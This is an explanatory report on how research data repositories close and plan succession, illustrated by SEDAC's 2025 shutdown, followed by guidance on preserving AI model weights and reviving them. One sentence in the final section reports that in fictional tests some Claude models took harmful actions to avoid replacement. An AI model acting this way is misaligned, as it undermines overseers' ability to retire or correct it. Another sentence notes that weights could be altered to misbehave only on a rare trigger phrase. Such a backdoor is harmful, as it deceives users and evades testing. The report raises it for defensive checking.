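A repository may promise to keep files for longer than it will exist. The files can survive its closure if another organisation takes them over, along with the rights to keep them and responsibility for their care. A succession plan sets out how this will happen. The main certification schemes all call for an arrangement of this kind, but in the largest study so far, nearly half of the closed repositories left no public sign of where their data had gone.

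### How often repositories close

Strecker, Pampel and colleagues (2023), in *Disappearing repositories*, measured closures with re3data, an international registry of research data repositories. In January 2023 the registry listed 3,069 repositories, 223 of them with an end date. They visited the website of each of the 223 and removed duplicates and repositories that had not really closed, which left 191 closures, or 6.2% of the registry. They counted a repository as closed if its data was no longer accessible at any address, or if its website carried a notice that the service had ended.

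The researchers found both a start and an end date for 158 of these repositories, which had lasted between 1 and 57 years, with a median of 12. That median doesn't predict how long a new repository will last, because it leaves out the thousands still running. If most of the closures came after re3data opened in 2012, the registry recorded about 17 a year, well under 1% of the repositories it now lists. The true rate is probably higher, since closures are easy to miss. An older study of biological databases, which Strecker and colleagues cite, found that 75% had closed or stopped updating within 18 years.

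Gibson and Thaney (2026) write that nearly 200 research data repositories have closed over the last 25 years, more than half of them since 2018. They give no source, but their count matches the earlier study so closely in number and period that they probably used the same data. If so, the count leaves out every repository that has closed since January 2023, including the American closures of 2025.

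Strecker and colleagues found no explanation for 120 of the 191 repository closures. Of the other 71 repositories, 37 closed because their parent organisation was reorganising or considered their work finished, and 27 because they lost funding. These categories overlap, since a university that merges two services to save money may call it a reorganisation. Technical problems contributed to five closures and security incidents to two, so better disks and more frequent checks would have prevented very few of these closures.

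Of the 191 repositories, 84 (44%) named another repository that had taken over their data, and 23 (12%) still provided limited access themselves, for example through a plain list of files to download. Six did both. The remaining 90 did neither, and their data may be lost. Some may have moved their data without announcing it, but a researcher who follows an old citation to a dead website still wouldn't know where to find it.

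One of the 90, BIIACS, opened in 2008 and earned the Data Seal of Approval in 2013. In its application, it committed to keeping its data in perpetuity. It closed in 2018 for unknown reasons without naming a successor, and its identifiers, which were meant to be permanent, no longer work.

A repository that takes over the data may later close too, as happened in three cases. Two of these successors passed the data on to repositories that are still open, but Strecker and colleagues found no evidence that the third did.

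An orderly closure is possible when the parent organisation survives. In 2019 the US National Library of Medicine moved the contents of its toxicology databases into its other services. It announced the moves beforehand, documented them in detail, and years later still maintained a page showing where everything had gone.

### How much warning they get

Some repositories know their closing date from the start because they depend on a project grant. Others get little notice. The Arts and Humanities Data Service, a well-established British repository, learned less than 12 months ahead that it would lose all its funding (Recker, Pegelow and colleagues, *Hope for the Best, Plan for the Worst*, 2026).

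How funders support repositories makes such losses more likely. Gibson and Thaney explain that a researcher can win a grant for work that depends entirely on a repository's data, while the repository gets nothing. About 65% of the money that does go to open research infrastructure pays for research and development, such as new features, and only a few funders cover most of the direct operating costs. Universities also contribute, but each can cut its $5,000 or $50,000 without noticing that others are doing the same. Gibson runs Dryad, a data repository with a budget of under $2 million a year, and Thaney runs an organisation that campaigns for such funding, so both have an interest in the argument. Their account still fits the 27 closures that Strecker and colleagues traced to lost funding.

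A rescue can preserve a repository's data without keeping its service running. In early 2025 the US Agency for International Development (USAID) suspended access to the databases of the Demographic and Health Surveys, which hold decades of data on population, health and nutrition from more than 90 countries. Researchers in Malawi lost access to data that informed treatment programmes for about a million people with HIV. After the government dismantled USAID, the Gates Foundation paid to restore access to the existing data. But its grant lasts three years, and 23 countries still had unfinished or unanalysed surveys.

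Earth Science Information Partners' *Repository Resilience in Practice* (2026) draws on surveys and focus groups with repository staff, data users and volunteer archivists in more than 14 countries. It concludes that repositories are generally well prepared for routine operations but much less prepared for shocks to the whole system. Its main advice is to avoid depending on any single funder, person, institution or system.

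### What the standards ask for

Metric 3.1.2.1 of ISO 16363 requires an "appropriate succession plan, contingency plans, and/or escrow arrangements" in case the repository closes, its parent or funder substantially changes its scope, or the repository can no longer commit to preserving particular files. CCSDS adds that the repository needs a formal plan with identified procedures, not just an informal idea of where the data would go.

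The notes give several examples of evidence. A repository can place its critical software and documentation in escrow, so that someone else could rebuild it, and it can set aside a reserve fund. It can also sign an agreement with a successor that transfers responsibility for the files and the rights needed to continue the service. The words "and/or" let a repository choose among these arrangements, so a depositor can't assume that a certified repository has all of them.

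APTrust's *Succession, contingency, escrow plans* shows how one American preservation consortium addresses this metric. The consortium's governance manual describes how it would dissolve and distribute its assets, and a separate policy sets out members' rights during that process. Its succession policy covers a reserve fund and financial review. These documents at least give members specific provisions to question before a crisis.

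Under Metric 3.1.2.2, the repository must monitor its situation so that it knows when to carry out the plan. CCSDS suggests comparing the time a handover would take with the time left in the current funding cycle, allowing for any gap before the next one.

If a repository needs three months to agree terms with a successor, five months to transfer and check its data, and four months as a safety margin, it should start closing when its guaranteed funding falls to 12 months. A repository funded by yearly grants never has more than that, so it would have to start closing on the first day of each grant. Signing the agreement in advance would reduce the time it needs to nine months. CCSDS also suggests keeping copies of all archival information packages in a form that doesn't depend on the repository's own software, so that staff could transfer them at very short notice.

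The comparison works only if the funder pays as promised until the end of the cycle. If the funder stops halfway through, the repository gets no warning from the comparison.

CoreTrustSeal's requirement R03, on continuity of service, includes preparations to hand over files and services to another repository. *Conversational CoreTrustSeal*, which its disclaimer describes as a working paper without the board's endorsement, distinguishes this kind of succession from business continuity and disaster recovery. Business continuity keeps a service running through difficulties, and disaster recovery restores it after a failure. A good backup helps a repository reopen after a fire, but it doesn't by itself arrange for another repository to take the data.

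The same paper says that applicants must show they have considered the worst case but need not provide a blueprint for replacing all their expert services. This limit is reasonable for a small repository, but it means a plan can pass review while leaving most of the difficult work for later.

The nestor Seal's criterion C12 sets a higher aim: another organisation should continue the preservation work in full. Recker and colleagues summarise it as requiring the repository to take precautions so that it can plan and complete the transition in good time. To do this, the repository must have documented its processes and technology, especially its export formats. The criterion also mentions documented deficiencies, from which a depositor could learn which parts of the plan are missing.

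In the comparison of the three standards by Recker and colleagues, none of the listed measures is a trial transfer to the successor.

### A template for planning the exit

Until recently, repositories had little help with writing a succession plan. In a Berlin talk, *Schiffbruch mit Daten* ("Shipwreck with Data"), Pegelow and Mauer (2026) said there had been no practical examples of how to meet R03, even internationally. With colleagues from three German research institutes, they spent two and a half years developing questions for repositories to answer. The result is the *Template for preparing a cessation plan* (2026) from VerbundFDB, the German network for educational research data to which the institutes belong.

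CoreTrustSeal (2026) endorsed the work on 19 June 2026. Its board encouraged certified repositories to build the template into their risk management and new applicants to use it when preparing their evidence for R03.

The template has one part for the supplying repository, which may have to close, and another for the receiving repository, which might take the data. Both parts cover the same three subjects.

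| Subject | What the supplying repository records | What the receiving repository needs to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Content and services | What makes the collection distinctive; which datasets must survive; what the preservation policy promises; what help users need | Whether the collection fits its mission; whether it can keep those promises and provide that help |
| Law and organisation | Agreements with depositors and users; ties to a parent body or network; whether it may pass on the data and its users' details | Whether it can offer access on similar terms and take on the duties to depositors |
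| Technology | Number, size and formats of files; descriptive records; identifiers; storage and access systems | Whether its systems can accept all this; whether the identifiers can move too |

For the table of river heights, staff working through the legal questions might find that the 1998 deposit agreement allows only the original repository to distribute the file. If they discover this while the river authority still exists, they can ask it to sign an amendment, but twenty years later there may be nobody left to ask. They might also find, from the technical questions, that the preferred successor accepts CSV files but has no place to store the separate guide to the columns, without which the file would be hard to use.

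If both repositories complete the template, they can compare answers and quickly see whether a transfer is realistic. A repository can also complete it alone to find out what it would need from a successor before approaching one.

Recker and colleagues recommend starting as early as possible. A new repository can easily write a transfer clause into its deposit agreements and organise its files so that they don't depend on one system. After several years, staff know better what the collection contains and what users need. If they wait until closure is announced, they may find no one willing to take even part of the collection. The template suggests updating the plan whenever the repository applies for or renews CoreTrustSeal, and putting one person in charge.

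Staff may find the subject awkward, because a repository's main selling point is that it will last. Recker and colleagues argue that planning for closure should increase depositors' trust. That seems right for a depositor who has read the closure figures, though such a plan might not reassure a nervous university administrator.

The template covers only the first steps: deciding what to transfer, and finding and assessing possible successors. The repositories still have to sign an agreement, find the money and move the data. The questions also come from social science and education research, and may not suit other collections. The biggest gap is that nobody knows how many repositories would accept another's holdings, or on what conditions. Recker and colleagues propose collecting this information, and raise the possibility of a national system in which repositories agree to support one another.

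### The closure of SEDAC

The Socioeconomic Data and Applications Center (SEDAC) had a certificate, a preservation plan and a named partner, but still had to improvise when it lost its funding. It was a NASA data centre that Columbia University in New York had run since 1998. It combined social and environmental data for researchers, planners and aid organisations, and its best-known product mapped the world's population on a regular grid.

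*Things Fall Apart* (de Sherbinin, 2026), an account by SEDAC's former manager in the *Data Science Journal*, puts the collection at 300 datasets, or about 6 terabytes. NASA (2025) later counted more than 350 data collections. SEDAC had close to 210,000 registered users, who downloaded about 17,000 files a month, and it held CoreTrustSeal certification.

The main events took place within eight months of 2025.

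| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late January | NASA tells its data centres to remove terms related to environmental justice, diversity, equity and inclusion from their websites |
| 7 March | NASA orders SEDAC to stop work, as part of a wider set of orders to federally funded projects at Columbia |
| Early April | Staff find that SEDAC's data has disappeared from NASA's catalogue, although SEDAC's own servers are still running; they start planning a rescue |
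| Late April | They begin working with a team at Harvard and Boston University |
| 30 April | An official letter ends the contract |
| Early June | The Harvard and Boston team begins serious work on the transfer |
| 17 June | NASA has all the datasets back in its own catalogue |
| 18 September | The collection opens at Harvard Dataverse, a general-purpose data repository |

SEDAC's application for CoreTrustSeal had described a long-standing commitment by Columbia's libraries to host its data if the contract ended, and cited a 2022 memorandum of understanding. But the memorandum covered hosting on Academic Commons, the university's online repository, which limited file sizes. SEDAC would have had to separate its large datasets from its small ones, and its staff wanted to keep everything in one place so that users could find it. A test upload of the largest datasets in 2022 would have revealed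 the problem.

The other options had problems too:

- Zenodo, a repository run by CERN, required programming, and SEDAC had been short of a programmer even before the order.
- Borealis, a Canadian repository, was promising, but SEDAC's data team expected to lose their jobs within weeks.
- Servers at Columbia's own earth observatory would have needed continuing money and maintenance.
- Esri's Living Atlas, a collection of digital maps, suited the maps but not the large holdings of tables.
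- ICPSR, a social science data archive, charged annual fees that SEDAC's parent centre would have struggled to pay.

The shortage of people affected every option. Twelve SEDAC staff lost their jobs, and de Sherbinin thought it unreasonable to expect them to spend their last weeks on a rescue when they needed to look for work. Many helped anyway, but a succession plan can't depend on departing staff doing so.

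De Sherbinin then sent a question to Harvard Dataverse through its online help form, without much hope of an answer, and got a reply within hours. Harvard put him in touch with CAFE, a climate and health research centre it ran with Boston University. CAFE had money for staff to load the data and adapt Harvard's descriptive records to SEDAC's needs. Harvard Dataverse also had its own endowment and a mirror in Canada.

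By early September the CAFE team had uploaded more than two-thirds of the high-value data. Work on the largest and oldest datasets was still under way when de Sherbinin published his account in March 2026. Most of the delay came from finding a host, waiting for its staff to become available, and adapting the data and its descriptions to a different system. Transferring the data was a smaller obstacle, since an ordinary 100-megabit connection could carry 6 terabytes in less than six days.

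The rescue also depended on Columbia's policy of keeping the copyright in its researchers' work. De Sherbinin writes that the rescue would have been impossible if the university had signed its rights over to NASA.

Meanwhile, NASA had copied the data from SEDAC's servers before they shut down. Its staff had been told not to communicate with SEDAC, so the Columbia team learned of the copy only later. NASA reported that it had moved all the datasets to its cloud storage by 17 June, three months before the Harvard collection opened. Users had gone without the official copy for more than two months, and some download links were still broken the following year. NASA also said it would not update the datasets.

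SEDAC's certification documents had cited NASA's commitment to preserve data beyond the life of its projects, and NASA did eventually preserve SEDAC's data. But SEDAC could not count on that happening at the time, because NASA had ended the contract, removed the data from its catalogue and stopped answering questions. Harvard holds a second copy outside the government's control.

The two copies have different identifiers because SEDAC transferred its original DOIs to NASA and Harvard created new ones. De Sherbinin considered this a minor drawback compared with the benefit of long-term access, but future readers may not realise that two citations refer to the same dataset.

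The rescuers shared SEDAC's weakness, because the US government also funded CAFE. CAFE's three-year grant dated from 2024, and the government suspended Harvard's federal funding during 2025. Harvard Dataverse's endowment offered some protection, but SEDAC was lucky that its partner still had money, because a wider or earlier cut could have removed the staff who loaded the data.

### What SEDAC nearly lost, and what its discs could have saved

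SEDAC did worse with its internal files, such as the source data from which staff had built the published datasets. Its servers needed expensive software licences. When those licences ended and staff shut down parts of the hardware, they found that other systems depended on them, and many internal files became inaccessible. De Sherbinin says the team was too slow to copy these files, even to temporary drives, and later spent much time trying to recover them. A published population map may remain readable without its source data, but researchers will find it harder to check or rebuild.

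As a last resort, SEDAC kept a full offline archive of its published data on DVDs and Blu-ray discs, and was copying that archive to low-cost cloud storage at Amazon. The discs did not depend on a valid licence, and an order to shut down a server would not have erased them. If every other plan had failed, someone could have copied the data from the discs to a new archive.

The discs would have preserved the data, but SEDAC's users could not have downloaded any of it until someone had found working drives, read every disc, checked the files and loaded them into another repository. Six terabytes would fill about 240 standard Blu-ray discs, or more if many were DVDs, and someone would have had to keep them all safe. The cloud copy would have been quicker to restore, but only while someone kept paying for the storage.

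Neither kind of copy would have replaced the staff. De Sherbinin cites a warning from Steven Diggs, a data specialist who advised on the rescue, that people can save data and still lose the knowledge of its strengths, weaknesses and proper uses. SEDAC's specialists, for example, knew which of several population datasets suited a given question. Documentation of such knowledge matters most when a repository closes.

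### A checklist for judging a succession plan

These cases suggest five things to look for in a plan. The first column of the table gives the minimum, and the others describe evidence that should reassure a depositor and evidence that should not.

| Minimum | Good evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A signed successor | An agreement that covers this collection and states the successor's limits on size, format and services | A general memorandum, or a list of likely candidates |
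| A tested transfer | A dated report from a trial in which the successor's staff loaded and used real packages | An export function that nobody has tried |
| Money set aside | A reserve for staff, licences and storage during the handover, which the parent and funder can't take back | A line in next year's budget |
| Rights to transfer | Deposit agreements that let a successor keep, copy and distribute the files | Permission that applies only to the present repository |
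| An independent trigger | A written condition that the successor or another outside body can confirm and act on | A decision that only the failing repository can make |

The successor should not share the repository's main weaknesses. Columbia's libraries belonged to the same university as SEDAC, and the stop-work order was one of many that Columbia's researchers received. De Sherbinin suggests that repositories agree in advance to help one another, including across borders within the same research field. Three successors in re3data closed, so a depositor should also ask whether the successor has its own succession plan.

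The trial should include the largest, oldest and oddest packages, because these are likely to cause the most trouble. The people who built the collection should not help with it.

The size of the reserve depends mainly on how many people the handover needs. If it would occupy three people for nine months, at $100,000 a year each, the repository needs $225,000 for salaries alone. It should offer those staff a bonus or a contract that lasts until the transfer is finished, so they don't leave early for other jobs. A reserve held in the parent university's general account offers little protection if the university itself is in trouble.

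Rights can vary within a collection. SEDAC distributed many datasets made by other organisations, and the university's own copyright would not be enough to hand those over. The repository should therefore check its rights for each dataset or depositor. It should also look for terms that could hinder a handover, such as the clause that lets publishers withdraw their files if CLOCKSS closes.

The trigger is the hardest part to design, because managers of a struggling repository have reasons to wait. They may hope for a new grant, as SEDAC's staff at first hoped negotiations would reverse the stop-work order. They may also lose the legal power or the staff to act. A better arrangement lets the successor step in if, for example, the repository misses two monthly status reports and then fails to answer a written notice within 30 days. The notice period guards against false alarms. Re3data had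 recorded an end date for the repository TreeBASE, which later came back online after an unannounced interruption.

The successor can act on such a trigger only if it already has the data, since a repository that has lost its staff may be unable to send anything. For a collection the size of SEDAC's, storing a copy would cost about $1,500 a year at Amazon's standard price of roughly $250 a terabyte. The successor could keep the copy closed until the trigger event and update it whenever the repository accepts new material. Each update would also test part of the transfer before it was needed.

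## What to store so that an AI model can run again

A successor that inherits only a model's weights has a huge file of numbers and no instructions for using them, so it also needs the rest of the OAIS archival information package.

### The parts of the package

| Part | What to store | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Every learned number, at the precision the developer used | There is no model |
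| Architecture definition | The order of the calculations, the number and size of the layers, and every constant | Nobody knows how to combine the numbers |
| Tokenizer | The rules that turn text into numbered tokens (words or pieces of words) and back | The model receives the wrong numbers and produces gibberish |
| Inference code and dependencies | The program that runs the model, with the exact versions of its libraries and drivers | Someone has to write a new program |
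| Numerical format | How the bits encode each number, and the precision of the sums | Software misreads the weights, or the answers drift |
| System prompts and tools | Hidden instructions, the template around each message, tool descriptions and settings | The model runs but behaves differently from the product people used |
| Safety filters | Separate programs that screen requests and answers, with their thresholds | The model may answer requests that the public service blocked |
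| Evaluation results | Test questions, answers and scores | Nobody can tell whether the revived model works properly |
| Provenance and licences | Version names, dates, signed hashes and terms of use | Nobody can prove which model it is or show a right to run it |

The weights are the only part that nobody could recreate. Training involves randomness, so even the original developer, with the same code and data, would probably get a different model. A programmer could, however, rewrite lost inference code from a good description.

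A package should include some complete inputs exactly as the model received them, because a message template can add text that changes the output. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports that the template of Meta's Llama 3.2 normally inserts the current date. When tests ran over two days, the change of date alone altered the outputs for up to 37.6% of prompts.

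Archivists who write about AI usually ask for more than a working model. *Algorithms, Archives, and the Layers We Usually Forget*, an archivist's essay, also calls for keeping the training code, the training data or a description of it, and records of risk assessments and approvals. The essay distinguishes paradata, which records people's decisions about a system, from processual data, such as logs, which records what the system did. If a benefits office used a model to reject a claim in 2026, an investigator could run a stored copy to see how the model tends to respond to such claims, but would need the log to see what text it received that day and what it answered.

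A repository can run a model without these extra records, and the training data may be too large or legally risky to keep. The repository should decide what to collect by writing down its preservation objectives, for example that a researcher can reproduce the published test scores to within one percentage point. It should address licences and consent at the time of deposit, because Tonkin and Tourte warn in *Challenges in Data Preservation for AI and ML Systems* (2024) that these may be extremely difficult to establish afterwards.

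In a 2023 talk, William Kilbride of the Digital Preservation Coalition doubted that OAIS could handle AI, except perhaps for a small, self-contained system with precise and stable requirements for reproducibility. He added in a 2024 talk that AI systems keep learning from their own outputs and so have no steady state. That is true of some systems, but the weights of a language model usually stay fixed between releases. A dated copy of the weights and code is large, but it is much more self-contained than the search engines Kilbride compared AI to.

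### What a safetensors file records

Safetensors is a common file format for weights, created by the AI company Hugging Face. It stores weights as tensors, which are grids of numbers, and a large model has thousands of tensors. The file begins with eight bytes that give the length of the header, which is readable text listing each tensor's name, number format, dimensions and position. The numbers follow the header. An entry might show that one tensor has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns in bfloat16, a two-byte number format, and occupies the first 134,217,728 bytes of the data.

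A programmer with a one-page description of the safetensors format could write software to read it. This makes it much better for long-term storage than pickle, Python's own way of saving objects, which many older models use. *Les Houches guide to reusable ML models in LHC analyses* (Araz, Buckley and colleagues, 2023) rejects pickle for preservation because it is specific to Python, sensitive to versions and dependent on other software. A pickle file can also run hidden commands when someone opens it, whereas a safetensors file contains only data.

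A safetensors file does not record the calculation that uses the tensors. In most language models, "attention heads" work in parallel to relate the words of a text to one another. The 8,192 columns in the example might belong to 64 heads of 128 columns each, or to 128 heads of 64. The stored tensor is the same in both cases, and a program written for the wrong number of heads could run without an error message and produce nonsense.

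The format also has no tokenizer and no checksum of its own. Developers usually put the missing settings in a separate small file, which may give only the name of an architecture that a particular software library can build. The package should describe that architecture in full, in case the library disappears.

ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) is a format that stores the calculation along with the weights. Araz and colleagues recommended it as the main format for neural networks in particle physics, but noted that it did not support some newer designs and that industry developed it to move models between platforms, with little thought for the long term. A safetensors file with a complete written specification depends on less software, though a repository could keep an ONNX copy as well.

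### Reviving models from the ATLAS experiment

Physicists have tried to rerun other people's models from published files. Researchers on ATLAS, a large detector at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, train models to pick out collisions that might reveal new particles. Outside physicists want to run the same models on simulated collisions to test other theories. Araz and colleagues describe several attempts to do this.

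| ATLAS search | What ATLAS published | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Squarks and gluinos | Weights, selection code and the expected distribution of scores | An outside team's results agreed well with ATLAS's |
| Supersymmetry with many b-jets | A network in ONNX, with code showing how to prepare the inputs | Agreement was generally good, though one tool accepted up to 30% fewer collisions |
| R-parity-violating supersymmetry | A network in ONNX and selection code, but no way to reproduce one input | All five tools that tried it had trouble matching ATLAS's figures |
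| Unusual collisions involving a Higgs boson | Weights and Python code, with no description of the inputs or outputs | Araz and colleagues report no successful reuse |

The missing input in the third case was a score from another ATLAS model, which outsiders could not run. Some of the disagreement appeared before the network processed the data, so the network file was only part of the problem. Outsiders would have a similar difficulty with a language model that relied on a private search service.

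Even an intact model file can lack information needed to run the model correctly. *Enabling stable preservation of ML algorithms in high-energy physics with petrifyML* (Buckley, Corpe and colleagues, 2025) describes software that converts old models to ONNX or plain code. One ATLAS format does not record whether the final score needs converting to a probability, because that depends on which function the user's program calls. One published model never used its last input, so the file contained no trace of it. The original files needed to settle such questions are often unpublished or lost.

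The ATLAS models are much smaller than a modern language model, and most of these attempts came within a few years of publication. The attempts still show how quickly a model becomes hard to use when its makers leave out the instructions.

### Keeping the software usable

The quickest way to keep a model runnable is to store its whole software environment in a container, which packages a program with its libraries and system files. CERN does this for software from ALEPH, an experiment on a collider that closed in 2000, using a container with an old version of CERN's Linux (Bellis, Boyd and colleagues, 2026, *Data Preservation in High Energy Physics*).

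A container does not include the operating system's core or the GPU, the type of processor that runs most large models. The container will be of little use if its old libraries do not work with future GPUs. Bellis and colleagues also warn that changes in computer security, such as the removal of old encryption methods, especially threaten frozen programs. A model's container should therefore run without a network connection and include everything it would otherwise download.

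Another approach is to keep the software up to date or rewrite it from a specification. Two other experiments on the same collider, DELPHI and OPAL, can run their software directly on recent versions of Linux because people have maintained the old library it depends on. Bellis and colleagues expect the present version to work until the early 2030s, so this approach needs money and programmers every few years.

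The software that runs a language model may be easier to rewrite than a physics experiment's software. A basic program for running a standard design can fit in about a thousand lines of code, because the weights are in a separate file. The program would be slow, and newer designs need more code, but a future programmer could read it and adapt it to new hardware. Rewriting can introduce small mistakes, so the programmer needs stored inputs and outputs to check the new program against.

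Emulation offers the most exact results. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) presents an emulator that runs on an ordinary processor and predicts every bit of a model's calculations on several NVIDIA GPUs. Cankaya tested it on all 36 layers of Qwen 3 4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters. The emulator draws on other researchers' measurements of how GPUs multiply matrices. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (Khattak and Mikaitis, 2025) describes software models of this multiplication and compares them with real GPUs on millions of random inputs. *Hawkeye* (2026) reproduces the same kind of multiplication on ordinary processors.

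These emulators imitate only a GPU's arithmetic, so they cannot start an old container. Running a trillion-parameter model this way would also be extremely slow. They would be most useful to a court that had to decide whether a particular model could have produced a particular answer. Researchers need to measure the old GPUs while working ones still exist. For one type of GPU instruction, Cankaya saved a 4-gigabyte table of the results for every possible 32-bit input.

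A repository should keep both a container and a full specification with a simple reference program. The container will probably be more convenient for the first ten years, and the specification will matter more after that. While both work, staff can use one to find mistakes in the other. Araz and colleagues recommend regularly converting stored models to current formats and retesting them.

Kilbride suggested that people might eventually ask a newer AI to answer in the style of an old one. He recognised that users would then have to understand the newer system's limits as well. An imitation would be poor evidence of how the original would have answered a new question.

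### Why answers may change on new hardware

Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can affect the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, and adding the other 0.4 leaves it at 100. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

A GPU splits long sums into parts and adds them in an order that depends on its design and software. The order can also depend on batch size, the number of requests the GPU handles at once. Different orders can give slightly different totals, and this can change which of two almost equally likely words the model chooses. Every later word depends on that choice, so the rest of the answer may be completely different.

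Cooper and colleagues cite earlier tests of the same models in 12 hardware and software configurations. Accuracy on a mathematics competition varied by up to 9%, and answer length by up to 9,000 tokens. Their own software fixes the order of addition, and its results for the main multiplications were identical on three generations of GPU. The software does not cover every step of the calculation, so complete answers could still differ.

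Much of this variation disappears if the conditions stay the same. Cankaya got identical bits from repeated runs with the same type of GPU, software versions, number format, batch size and division of work between GPUs. The exceptions were certain programs for weights compressed to small integers. The package should record these conditions, although a repository in 2060 may be unable to recreate them.

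### An acceptance test

A test of a revived model must allow for harmless rounding but detect a wrong or damaged model. It could work like this:

1. Before retiring the model, the developer chooses 1,000 prompts that cover its main languages and uses, including long documents, computer code and requests it should refuse. It saves each complete input as token numbers.
2. The developer runs the model and saves the first 300 tokens of each answer. For each token, it also saves the 20 most likely candidates and their probabilities.
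3. It repeats the test on several types of GPU and with different batch sizes. At each step it gives the model the saved answer so far, so that one different word cannot spoil the rest of the comparison.
4. It also tests some deliberately wrong versions, such as the previous release, a copy with compressed weights and a copy without the system prompt. It then sets a pass mark that allows the harmless variation but rejects the wrong versions.
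5. The repository's staff rebuild the model using only the package, run the same test and compare the probabilities.
6. They repeat the test every few years and whenever they change the hardware or software.

The expected results would take up only 48 megabytes, at eight bytes for each candidate and its probability. The invented figures below show the comparison for the token that follows "The river rose".

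| Next word | Stored probability | New hardware | Wrong version |
|---|---|---|---|
| quickly | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| overnight | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| again | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Average difference | | 0.007 | 0.123 |

With a pass mark of 0.02, the new hardware would pass and the wrong version would fail. A single token is weak evidence, but the full test covers 300,000 tokens. The pass mark should allow more variation for probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, because Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, found that rounding had a significant effect on these and much less on those near 0 or 1.

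There is good evidence that such comparisons can work. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's output tokens with the predictions of a trusted copy. Within 300 tokens, the method could distinguish the correct model almost perfectly from one with weights compressed to four bits. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes how to choose the pass mark by comparing two sets of answers from the same model, then answers from different models, and finding the threshold that best separates the two cases.

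The test cannot prove that two models are identical. Someone could alter the weights so that the model misbehaves only when a prompt contains a rare phrase, and the 1,000 test prompts might not include that phrase. The repository would detect the change by comparing the weights' current hash with one recorded before the alteration. But a matching hash cannot show that the new inference code works, so the repository needs both the test and the hash.

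### Storing and checking a trillion parameters

A model with one trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. A disk that reads 200 megabytes a second needs about 2.8 hours to read one copy. Five copies take up 10 terabytes, and checking them all at that speed takes about 14 hours. At Amazon's standard price of roughly $250 a terabyte per year, storing them would cost about $2,500 a year. Bellis and colleagues put the price of tape at about a third of that of disk.

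Running the model costs much more than storing it. The weights alone would fill 25 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and the calculations need more memory. A repository would probably rent this equipment for each acceptance test and should budget for the rental.

Every stored bit needs protection because the damage from a single error is unpredictable. A bfloat16 number has one bit for its sign, eight for its exponent and seven for its fraction. For positive numbers of ordinary size, its value is:

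(1 + fraction ÷ 128) × 2^(exponent − 127)

The closest bfloat16 number to 0.01 has an exponent of 120 and a fraction of 36, which gives 1.28125 × 2^−7, or about 0.01001. Its bits are 0 01111000 0100100.

| Bit that flips | New value | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.01007 | Increases the weight by 0.6% |
| Lowest exponent bit | 0.02002 | Doubles it |
| Sign bit | −0.01001 | Reverses its sign |
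| Top exponent bit | About 3.4 × 10^36 | Multiplies it by 2^128 |

The last error could overwhelm every sum that includes the weight and ruin the model's answers. The first would probably have no noticeable effect, so the acceptance test would miss it. Some large models also use only part of their weights for each token, so the test prompts might never use the damaged part. The repository therefore must hash the complete files, as it would for any other collection.

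Even valuable files can be damaged without anyone noticing, as happened at CERN. While checking the DELPHI collection, staff found that they had lost the original file for a historic collision, the first of its kind recorded at an electron–positron collider. They recovered the event from another file that happened to contain the raw data. Bellis and colleagues add that all CERN's copies of data from that collider are in the same building, and they advise the experiments to keep copies elsewhere.

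### What the weights leave out of a deployed assistant

A public chatbot combines a model with many other services, which may add hidden instructions, search the Web, choose between several models or block an answer. The developer can store the code and settings for most of these services, but not the live Web. The package should therefore include some saved search results, so that future users can repeat at least a few complete tasks.

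Saving the chatbot's website would not be enough either. In *Preserving the Past, Generating the Future*, Rodriguez and Thierstein note that the Wayback Machine can capture static pages but not functions that rely on a server, and conclude that archivists need the developers' cooperation. vale.rocks' *AI Model History is Being Lost* cites the original 2022 ChatGPT model as one the public has already lost. People can still read reports and old conversations, but they can't ask that model a new question.

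The weights also contain no record of a user's later conversations, unless the developer used those conversations for training. Many assistants save notes about the user and add relevant ones to the prompt, sometimes with parts of earlier conversations. The model uses this text when it answers, but its weights don't change.

Preserving a particular AI character requires more than the model's weights. Suppose a woman has talked for four years with a companion she calls Theo. Theo's general way of speaking comes from the weights and the system prompt, but his name, their shared jokes and his information about her life come from the saved notes and conversations. If a repository kept only the weights, the restored model would have no information about her. If she loaded the notes into a newer model, it might have the facts but no longer sound like Theo.

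To bring back something close to the Theo she knew, the repository would need the weights, system prompt, notes and conversation history. It would also need the software that chose which notes to add to each prompt, and any small set of extra weights the company had trained for that character. Even then, the revived Theo could respond differently if the software selected different notes. An acceptance test for a character should therefore include some prompts that already contain the user's notes.

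These records are far more private than the model. They may describe the user's health or quote messages from friends who never agreed to long-term storage. The user should be able to export them and decide whether to deposit them. A repository that accepts them should encrypt them, store them separately from the model, and record the exact model version they belong to. Tonkin and Tourte note that European law gives people a right to ask for their personal data to be erased. Separate storage lets the repository delete one person's records without changing the model's package or its hashes.

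## Who could hold model weights, and on what terms

Any repository can keep a model whose developer has published the weights, if the licence allows it. The weights of closed models, such as those behind Claude and ChatGPT, normally stay with the developer, so their survival depends on one company's choices and finances.

### What developers have promised

Anthropic, which makes Claude, appears to have made the most definite promise. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), it promised to keep the weights of all publicly released models, and of models it uses heavily in-house, for at least as long as the company exists. When Anthropic retires a model, it interviews the model about its development and use and keeps the transcript with the weights.

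Anthropic gave four reasons for its promise to preserve model weights. Some users value particular models, and researchers want to compare old models with new ones. In fictional tests, some Claude models took harmful actions to avoid replacement. Models might also have interests that retirement affects. Anthropic called the promise a small, low-cost first step, which is consistent with storage prices of about $2,500 a year for five copies of a trillion-parameter model.

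Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through the full process, in January 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying subscribers can still use it, and developers can apply for access. The company did not commit to offering the same access to other models. By 3 December 2026, it had retired seven more, and its *Model deprecations* still repeated the promise to keep the weights.

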